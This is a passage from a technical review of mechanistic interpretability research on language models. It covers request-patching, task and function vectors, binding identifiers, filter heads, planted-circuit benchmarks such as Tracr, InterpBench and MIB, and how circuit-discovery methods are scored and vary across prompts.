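Pythia-2.8b normally gave the correct name an average probability of 0.85 and the correct season 0.51. After the patch, it gave the name 0.69 and the season almost zero. Heads that had been copying the season stopped attending to it, and others attended to the name instead. Compared with the naturally written prompts, these heads gave the name 7% less attention on average, their direct effects were 11% weaker, and the direct effects of MLP blocks were 4.8% stronger.

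The two kinds of run had lists of top contributors that overlapped by 57%, compared with up to 83% in the controls for the same prompt. Patching the attention patterns alone raised the name's probability much less, but still reduced the season's probability to 0.06, so it largely removed the old answer without establishing the new one.

### Restoring a request

Variengien and Winsor then used request-patching to counteract text that distracts a model from the question. All the prompts asked which city a story was set in, but some also contained a passage that led the model to name a different city. They took the state at $L_2$ from one prompt they had checked themselves and patched it into the other prompts.

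For Pythia-12b, the patch raised accuracy on prompts with the most effective distracting text from 15.5% to 97.5%. For Pythia-410m, which was susceptible to a different text, accuracy rose from 0% to 70.5%. Without distracting text, the patch lowered accuracy from 100% to 98% in the larger model and raised it from 97% to 100% in the smaller one. The patch required no knowledge of the correct answers. However, every prompt asked for the same attribute, so one state could work for all of them.

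In a reply to a comment on his post, Variengien guesses that the distracting text changes the request, so that instead of looking for a city, the model looks for whatever follows a certain phrase. The patch would then restore the original request without changing how the model represents the story.

If this is right, comparing the two requests should also reveal when a model is following the wrong one. Variengien and Winsor tried two tests:

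1. Patch the trusted prompt's state into the suspect prompt and see whether the answer changes.
2. Patch the suspect prompt's state into the trusted prompt and see whether the answer changes.

When the most effective inserted text called for a wrong city, at least one of the tests gave a warning in 94% of cases for Pythia-12b and 80% for Pythia-410m. The tests failed when the text happened to call for the correct city. The first test is of little use then because both mechanisms lead to the same answer, and the second gave a warning in only 29% of cases for Pythia-12b, compared with 21% for a harmless inserted text.

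In Pythia-410m, the second test flagged only 6% of prompts with the text that misled this model, compared with 13% of prompts without any inserted text. It flagged 72% of prompts with the text that had misled the larger model, although this text had only a small effect on the smaller model's answers. Variengien and Winsor had assumed that a text that determines a wrong answer would also determine a right one. They could not tell whether the method had failed or the model had answered the question in these cases.

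### Task vectors

Other studies from 2023 transferred a task that the model had inferred from examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can infer that it should name a colour and answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the state at the last arrow summarises the rule. They write the hypothesis as

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

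Here $T$ is the model, $S$ is the set of examples and $x$ is the new word. The first layers compute a task vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$ from the examples, and the remaining layers apply it to $x$ through the function $f$.

In an ordinary run, the state at the last arrow could also contain information about the new word, and later layers could still use the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore computed the vector with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", in place of "Corn", then inserted it into a run that contained only "Corn →", with no examples.

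They tested 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without examples or a patch, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts that contained examples of a different task. When the examples showed how to name the next letter and the vector was for capitalisation, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. In two other mismatched pairs, it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time. The vector therefore had more influence than the examples at this stage, much as a patched request overrides the question in the base.

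The similarity to request-patching is limited, because a task vector combines with a single word, while a request combines with a story or a piece of code. Variengien gives an example with induction, where the source is "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" and the base is "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:". If the state at the last colon of the source contained only the rule "repeat what came before", the patched model should answer "E". It answers "3", so the state must also contain the letter "B", which the later layers look up in the base.

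### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for individual attention heads that carry the task. They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, where the examples no longer follow a rule, and replaced one head's output with its average. The head's score for a prompt $\tilde{p}$ and correct answer $y$ is

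$$\text{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

where CIE stands for causal indirect effect and $\bar{a}^t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. They chose the heads with the highest average score across tasks, ten in the case of the model GPT-J. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in H} \bar{a}^t$$

Here $H$ is the set of chosen heads. Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the last token's state, about a third of the way through the network, rather than replacing the state. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks.

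| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average state at one layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The function vector was much more effective than the average state when the prompt contained no examples. Shuffled examples are an easier test, probably because they still show the format and type of answer. Todd and colleagues included only words for which the model gave the right answer after ten examples, so the accuracies measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

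The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. In five sentence templates that ask what a word means, the antonym vector led GPT-J to produce an antonym within five tokens in 46.0% to 67.7% of cases, compared with at most 2.7% without the vector. The effect of function vectors declined sharply in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process them before the model can produce an answer.

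### Binding identifiers

To answer a request, a model must also track which facts in the context belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied prompts such as "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." They propose that the states at "Alice" and "France" contain matching vectors, called binding identifiers, and that the states at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain a different matching pair.

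They estimated the differences between these vectors by averaging over many prompts. Adding these differences to the states at the names or countries could swap the pairs, so that the model placed Alice in Bangkok. In another experiment, they replaced the states at "France" in every layer with those at "Bolivia" from another prompt. The model then answered "La Paz", which means that Bolivia took over France's connection with Alice.

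Random vectors did not work as identifiers, but vectors between two valid identifiers often did. The model had difficulty telling nearby identifiers apart, but identifiers further apart kept the pairs distinct. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare the identifiers.

The four kinds of intervention change different parts of the computation:

| Intervention | What researchers transfer | What it changes |
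|---|---|---|
| Request-patching | The whole state at the last token | Which question the model answers about the context |
| Task vector | The whole state at the last arrow | Which rule the model applies to a word |
| Function vector | The summed average outputs of selected heads | Which rule the model applies to a word |
| Binding identifier | Average differences between states in the context | Which facts the model treats as belonging together |

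In his post, Variengien considers binding identifiers complementary to request-patching. He leaves open whether a model turns a request into an identifier before it searches the context.

### Newer results on task vectors

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier. Later research has tested related ideas on newer models, but none of the studies below repeats the ORION experiments.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors at different positions in the prompt. The effective vectors came mostly from the colons just before an answer, as did effective task vectors. This suggests the model forms these transferable summaries of the task mainly when it needs them. However, function vectors did not work on prompts without examples in Gemma 3 models, so the method does not necessarily work on newer models.

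How a task vector forms is still poorly understood. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. A single vector may be too simple for tasks with several steps. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studied six such tasks in four models, blocking the models' access to the examples from different layers onwards. The results indicate that the models learn the steps of a task at different depths.

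### Binding in longer lists

In newer work on binding, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found a mixture of mechanisms in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models used all three ways of finding an item described above: the clause's position, the name in the question and a pointer to the item. They relied mostly on position at the beginning and end of the list, and more on the other two in the middle.

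One test checked whether the patched state held a pointer or a finished answer. In the source prompt, Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the base prompt. Patching the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", which is the expected result if the state contained only a pointer. Patching one layer later did make it answer "cod".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a causal model that combines the three mechanisms. It gives the item in clause $i$ the score

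$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses indicated by the position, the name and the pointer, and the $w$ terms are learned weights. The normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$ spreads the effect of position over neighbouring clauses, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on where the clause is. The name and the pointer each favour a single clause.

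This model scored about 0.95 in predicting the patched output of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. A model with exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all clauses as equally likely. These scores are based on probabilities averaged over many prompts, so predictions for individual prompts could be less accurate.

The balance changed when Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the name had less influence, and the model had little information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

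Different tasks may share some of these positional mechanisms. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied prompts that describe the contents of boxes and then say to put something else into them. In Gemma-2-2B, the subspaces that transmit position at the last token were very similar for objects in the initial description and objects added later.

### Where the request is before the last token

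Variengien and Winsor patched only the last token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports patching at every text token in a model that answers questions about images. The relevant information was first at the question token that names a shape. Up to about layer 15, copying that token's activation from the source input into the base input made the model answer the source's question about the base's image.

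At around layer 20, the same token contained a pointer to the answer. Attention heads then passed the pointer to the colon near the end of the prompt, which contained it from layers 23 to 29. Patching the colon at these layers transferred the pointer in up to 78.6% of cases. From layer 30, patching the colon transferred the source's answer letter itself. This closely parallels request-patching in another type of model and supports the hypothesis that much of the processing of a question happens before the last token. It also adds an intermediate stage, in which the colon contains a pointer to the answer but not yet the answer.

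### Heads that carry the request

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that search a list for what a request describes, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. In one of their examples, the source prompt is a request for the fruit in one list, and the base prompt is a request for the vehicle in another. They replaced only the queries of selected heads in Llama-70B, at the end of the base prompt, with the queries from the source prompt. If these queries contain the condition "is a fruit", the model should choose the fruit from the base prompt's list.

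Patching 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the model's heads, worked in 86.3% of test cases. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented these heads from reading the list, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads left it at 99.6%. The patch still worked in 80% of cases when the source's list contained no fruit, so the queries did not simply contain an answer.

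The same heads worked almost as well for professions (83.6%) but failed for rhymes (4.1%). They were also much less important for some other uses of a list. Disabling the heads found for counting reduced counting accuracy only to 89.8%.

Function-vector heads scored 0.2% in the same test. They may still play a part in such tasks, because the test replaces a head's query, while Todd and colleagues identified these heads by their outputs.

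### When the question comes first

Filter heads were much less useful when the question came before the list, and patching their queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model can then check each item while processing the list and store a mark on those that match, so that at the end it only has to find the marked item.

To test this, they replaced the states at each item with states from runs with other questions, chosen so that only one item would have a mark. That item answered neither the source's question nor the base's. They also patched in the source's states at the end of the prompt. When they patched the early and middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item. The marks had little influence when the question came after the list.

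This result is difficult to reconcile with ORION, where request-patching also worked on stories that followed the question. If the model had already marked "Bob" as the answer while reading the story, a patched request for the city should have had less effect. The difference in patching methods does not explain the conflict on its own. Variengien and Winsor replaced the whole state at the last token, while Sen Sharma and colleagues' main experiment replaced only the queries of selected heads, but the experiment with the marks also patched whole states. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, and neither tested the other's prompts. A city and a character's name also differ in type, so a model might find the city without relying on marks.

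## Can localisation methods recover a mechanism that is already known?

Conflicting results, such as those about marked list items, are hard to settle because nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model. Even the best-studied circuit, the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, is a hypothesis. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) patched that model's heads and MLP blocks one at a time. The model answered wrongly 2.8% of the time on average after a patch to a component in the circuit, and 0.9% of the time after a patch to one outside it. However, some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. The averages also leave out the first MLP block, which was not part of the original study, although patching it changed almost every answer. A discovery method that reported this block would be wrong according to the published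 circuit, even though the model may actually use the block for the task.

Researchers can obtain a network with a known circuit either by compiling a program into transformer weights or by training a network to implement a circuit they have chosen.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler for RASP, a small language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some RASP operations compute a value separately at each position, as an MLP block does. Others select positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

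One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", a first variable, `is_x`, has the values 1, 0, 0, 1. A second, `frac_prevs`, averages `is_x` over the positions so far, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, in which the tokens determine `is_x` and `is_x` determines `frac_prevs`.
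2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately, here `is_x` into an MLP block and `frac_prevs` into an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all other variables.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The resulting model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold one variable each. Researchers therefore know exactly where each variable is and which component computes it.

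Compiled models are much simpler than trained transformers. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no layer normalisation. They also have no superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions. A method that works on compiled models may depend on these properties.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by learning a linear map that compresses the residual stream. The program for counting "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to represent each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Training had changed the mechanism, so the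 compiler's description could no longer serve as an exact reference for checking a method's results. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

### Circuits trained into a network

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to implement known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs, and the last is a simplified circuit for IOI. The training method combines three objectives:

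- **Behaviour.** Without any intervention, the network should give the correct output.
- **Interchange.** After an interchange intervention on a component in the circuit, the network should give the output that the causal model predicts.
- **Strictness.** After an interchange intervention on a component outside the circuit, the output should still be correct.

An earlier method used only the first two. To see why the third is necessary, suppose the causal model computes $3x + 2$ and the network computes $a + b + c + 2$, with $a = 3x$, $b = x$ and $c = -x$. Only $a$ is supposed to be in the circuit. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching $a$ gives $15 + 1 - 1 + 2 = 17$, exactly as the causal model predicts. But patching $b$ gives $3 + 5 - 1 + 2 = 9$ instead of 5, so $b$ also affects the output. The strictness objective penalises this:

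$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathcal{N}_{V \leftarrow \text{Get}(\mathcal{N}(s),\,V)}(b)\big)$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are the base and source inputs, $y_b$ is the correct output for the base, and $V$ is a component outside the circuit. For later models, Gupta and colleagues patched a random selection of about half the outside components at once, to make them less likely to act as backups for each other.

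The trained networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than compiled models do. On one task, the KL divergence between a network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained transformer was 0.16 for the trained network and 6.87 for the Tracr model. However, networks with similar weight distributions can still have different mechanisms.

The IOI network has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit keeps only three steps of the GPT-2 small circuit: a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover head. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer, so the ground truth specifies the layer for each step but not the head.

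Patching a component in this circuit changed a median of 99% of answers, while patching one outside it changed at most 0.1%. Setting activations to zero separated the two groups less clearly. In one of the numerical tasks, zeroing some components outside the circuit changed every answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The circuit is therefore known mainly with respect to the kind of intervention used in training.

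### How discovery methods score edges

Most automatic methods give every edge a score and keep the highest-scoring ones. They differ in how they obtain the scores.

Exact edge patching applies path patching to each edge in turn and records the change in the logit difference. This takes a forward pass for every edge, which is too slow for large models. ACDC, a related method, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement has little effect. It tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place.

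**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. Haklay and colleagues built their position-aware method on this approximation. It is accurate only if the logit difference changes roughly linearly between the base and source activations. Suppose an activation $a$ contributes $m(a) = a^2$ to the logit difference, with $a = 0$ in the base run and $a' = 1$ in the source run. The true effect of the patch is 1, but the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0, so EAP estimates no effect.

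**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the gradient at several points between the two activations:

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + \frac{z}{Z}(a - a')}$$

With $Z = 5$, the points in the example are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The gradients there are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so the estimate is 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1. A version called EAP-IG-activations moves the activations themselves from one value to the other, one layer at a time. EAP-IG-inputs is faster because it gradually changes only the input embeddings, and the network computes everything else.

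A **learned mask** gives each edge a weight. Training adjusts all the weights together so that the masked network reproduces the full model's output with as few edges as possible. Mueller and colleagues used a version called uniform gradient sampling, in which the weight $\theta$ is the estimated probability that the edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step, the method keeps the edge, replaces it or mixes its base and source values in a random proportion. The chance of a mixture is $\theta(1 - \theta)$. For $\theta = 0.5$ this is 25%, while for $\theta = 0.9$ it is 9%, with an 85.5% chance of keeping the edge and a 5.5% chance of replacing it. As $\theta$ approaches 0 or 1, mixtures become rarer and training becomes more like testing a fixed circuit.

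### Recovering the planted IOI circuit

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI network, closely following Gupta and colleagues' method. They scored each discovery method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. If a method ranks five edges and the two circuit edges come first and third, five of the six pairs of a circuit edge and an outside edge are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

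| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, with averages as replacements | 0.78 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| EAP, with source activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

The best method recovered much of the circuit, but exact edge patching did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons why exact edge patching does not always perform best. It is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of changing several edges together.

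Neither noise from a small sample nor scoring each edge separately fully explains an AUROC of 0.28. Noise should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not far below it, and EAP also scores each edge separately but reached 0.73. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the method must have found something systematic about the edges, even though it ranked them the wrong way round.

Gupta and colleagues got quite different results in *InterpBench*. Of the five methods they tested on 16 planted circuits, ACDC, which also uses exact patches, did best overall. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC (p = 0.10). They take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

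They suggest that EAP did poorly because the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks satisfied the interchange and strictness objectives perfectly. This problem could be peculiar to planted circuits. EAP scored better on MIB's planted network, so even results on planted circuits depend on the network used.

### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

Ordinary models have no answer key, so researchers measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

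$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its replacement value. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 and the empty circuit one of −3.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of $(1.5 + 3.0)/(3.0 + 3.0) = 0.75$. If a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, its faithfulness is above 1.

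To compare methods instead of single circuits, Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. They then summarise the results in two measures:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits deviate from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest scores, and those for CMD from the edges with the largest absolute scores, which include edges that work against the right answer.

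As an example, take a method whose circuits have the following faithfulness:

| Share of edges | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| $\lvert 1 - f \rvert$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Averaging neighbouring values and multiplying by the width of each interval gives

$$\text{CPR} \approx 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1.15 + 0.5 \times 1.05 = 0.99$$

$$\text{CMD} \approx 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.19$$

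The CPR is close to 1 because the weak and the overly strong circuits cancel out, while the CMD records both as errors.

Both measures give very little weight to the smallest circuits, which researchers have the best chance of understanding. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the edges but matched the model perfectly from 2% onwards, its CMD would be only about 0.01.

### Scores for indirect object identification

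The table gives each method's CMD on IOI, with its CPR in parentheses. All the methods except information flow routes and the random baseline used source activations as replacements.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 (2.30) | 0.49 (1.21) | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 (1.20) | 0.15 (0.26) | 0.06 (1.29) | 0.01 (0.85) |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 (1.85) | 0.02 (1.63) | 0.04 (3.20) | 0.01 (2.08) |
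| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 (1.82) | 0.01 (1.63) | 0.03 (2.07) | 0.01 (1.60) |
| Learned mask | 0.03 (0.97) | 0.03 (0.98) | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 (0.58) | 0.69 (0.31) | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.83 (0.09) |
| Random | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.72 (0.28) | 0.69 (0.30) | 0.74 (0.25) |

Many of the circuits have a CPR well above 1, probably because they leave out components that reduce the preference for the right name, such as GPT-2's negative name movers. The learned mask's CPR stays close to 1 because the mask is trained to match the model, not to exceed it.

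The methods rank differently on ordinary models than on the planted circuit. Exact edge patching had the lowest AUROC in the table above but the best CMD in GPT-2. The information flow routes method scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without using interventions. It matched EAP-IG-inputs on the planted circuit but did much worse than it on all four ordinary models.

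The ranking of replacement values also reversed. Source activations clearly outperformed averages when EAP searched for circuits in GPT-2, but averages did slightly better on the planted circuit (0.78 compared with 0.73). The test on the planted circuit involves no replacements, so it does not favour either choice.

### Circuit entries at BlackboxNLP 2025

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track of the 2025 competition, according to Arad and colleagues. Their main ideas were:

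- **Combining methods.** One team averaged the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. It also used EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for a learned mask. A hybrid averaged the scores of all four methods.
- **Removing unstable edges.** Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on repeated samples of the training data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. It then chose a set proportion of edges with positive scores and the rest by absolute value, and replaced the usual greedy selection with integer linear programming, which optimises the choice of edges as a whole.
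- **Scoring whole paths.** The third team measured the effect of complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The hybrid reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 1.89 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.39 for exact edge patching on the same private test set. In Llama-3.1, the team that removed unstable edges raised the CPR from 2.04 to 2.39. CMD was already close to 0, so it had little room to improve. The path method did well in GPT-2 (CMD 0.02) but was not much better than chance in Qwen-2.5 (0.57), much like exact edge patching.

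Arad and colleagues list no scores on the planted circuit for any entry, so it is unclear whether the more faithful circuits were also more accurate. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared 1,680 outputs of four discovery methods on 14 tasks and found cases where the more faithful of two circuits did worse on held-out prompts. Both circuits in each comparison were the same size and came from the same method, so differences in size or method don't explain these cases.

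A reference circuit is not always a reliable standard. On a task about Python docstrings, the reference circuit scored 34% on held-out prompts, and several methods found circuits that scored higher. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports a circuit's behaviour separately from its overlap with other circuits because the two may not agree.

### Several valid explanations of one network

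Even a perfect search would not necessarily identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained multi-layer perceptrons to compute Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and check which ones satisfied the usual criteria. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

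1. Several circuits can reproduce the network's behaviour.
2. One circuit can have several interpretations.
3. Several algorithms can align with the same network.
4. One algorithm can align with different subspaces of the network.

Redundancy is a simple source of the first kind. If two hidden units compute the same value and either is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only one of them works as well as a circuit with only the other. The second kind can arise with an internal unit that is active only when both of its inputs are active. The unit computes AND if activity stands for "true", but OR if activity stands for "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

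These ambiguities also limit what we can learn from a planted circuit. The strictness objective in InterpBench makes components outside the planted circuit irrelevant to the task, which rules out many alternative circuits. But it does not determine how a component represents its variable, or whether a head works through its attention pattern or its values. Méloux and colleagues show that these ambiguities exist in networks far smaller than language models, so their results do not establish how common the ambiguities are in larger models.

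### From planted circuits to ordinary models

A method that recovers a planted circuit can find a mechanism when the mechanism is clear and the rest of the network is nearly irrelevant. Ordinary language models are harder because they do many tasks with the same components, while each InterpBench network does only one. Effects are also much more concentrated in the InterpBench networks. At the median, patching one component in the planted IOI circuit changed 99% of answers, while the same experiment on the published circuit in GPT-2 produced a wrong answer only 1.4% of the time.

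Failure on a planted circuit is more informative, but not conclusive either. Gupta and colleagues expect that methods which fail on InterpBench will not give faithful results in the largest language models. EAP did badly on their networks but often found faithful circuits in ordinary models, perhaps because ordinary models do not have such small gradients. Exact edge patching failed on MIB's planted circuit but did very well in GPT-2. These results contradict a strict version of the expectation, although they do not prove that the methods found the right circuits in ordinary models.

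A weaker test is whether a method can tell two known mechanisms apart. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components in six of the networks. In these six, the discovery procedure found circuits that differed in both their edges and their function. Unlike in InterpBench, the researchers did not assign the rules to particular components, so training determined how the networks implemented them.

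### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyse, without choosing their circuits in advance. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Each component is then connected to only a few others, which leaves fewer possible explanations to consider.

Researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. Removing only the components in a circuit sharply reduced performance. This suggests that the sparse models have fewer effective backups than GPT-2 small, which could still do IOI after all three of its name mover heads were disabled.

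Researchers don't know the true circuits of weight-sparse transformers, so they cannot use them to check whether a discovery method is right, as they can with a transformer compiled from a known program. They can, however, inspect much more of what they find. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which was not the case in dense models.

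To connect their findings to existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to match an existing dense one. They trained it jointly with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal states. Training rewards good predictions even when the computation passes through some layers of one model and some of the other. If this works, an intervention on an interpretable part of the sparse model can be translated into one on the dense model. However, good predictions alone do not show that the two models compute their answers in the same way between the bridges.

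## Do the located components hold across wordings, inputs and tasks?

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on the prompts that researchers used to find it and still say little about how the model handles other prompts. To check this, researchers have changed the wording of the template, the words in its slots, or the task itself. They usually compare the resulting circuits by their Jaccard overlap:

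$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges or components in both, divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 edges therefore have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of all edges overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 when $p$ is 10%. Repeating a search on new prompts of the same kind also rarely returns the same circuit, so an overlap of 0.5 between two conditions may be no lower than between two searches in one condition.

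### Extra mentions of a name

In an early test with changed prompts, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how they inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses of a prompt whose answer is "Mary". Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that rules out the repeated name can no longer identify the answer. A longer version adds another mention of Mary. The table gives average logit differences between the right and wrong names.

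| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One extra mention of the answer | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two extra mentions of the answer | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model on prompts that its algorithm should not be able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their method of isolating the circuit, which replaces every path outside the circuit with an average. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John", so the second "Mary" no longer produces a competing signal. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to "John", and the name movers then output "Mary".

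They also searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. These circuits contained all the original components and some additional edges from the new tokens. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for one extra mention and 85% for two. The same heads evidently handle the longer prompts, although the original circuit did not predict the full model's behaviour on them.

### Template groups in subject-verb agreement

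Larger changes of wording gave a different result. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue a sentence with a singular or plural verb. They used 15 sentence templates, each in a singular and plural version, and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

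Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, including IOI. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about 20% of the total, did not reproduce the model's behaviour as closely as Wu and colleagues required elsewhere.

Noise in the search could exaggerate such differences, so they used a new scoring method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Unlike EAP-IG, which multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient, CEAP weights the gradient at each step from the source input to the base input by how far the activation moves in that step:

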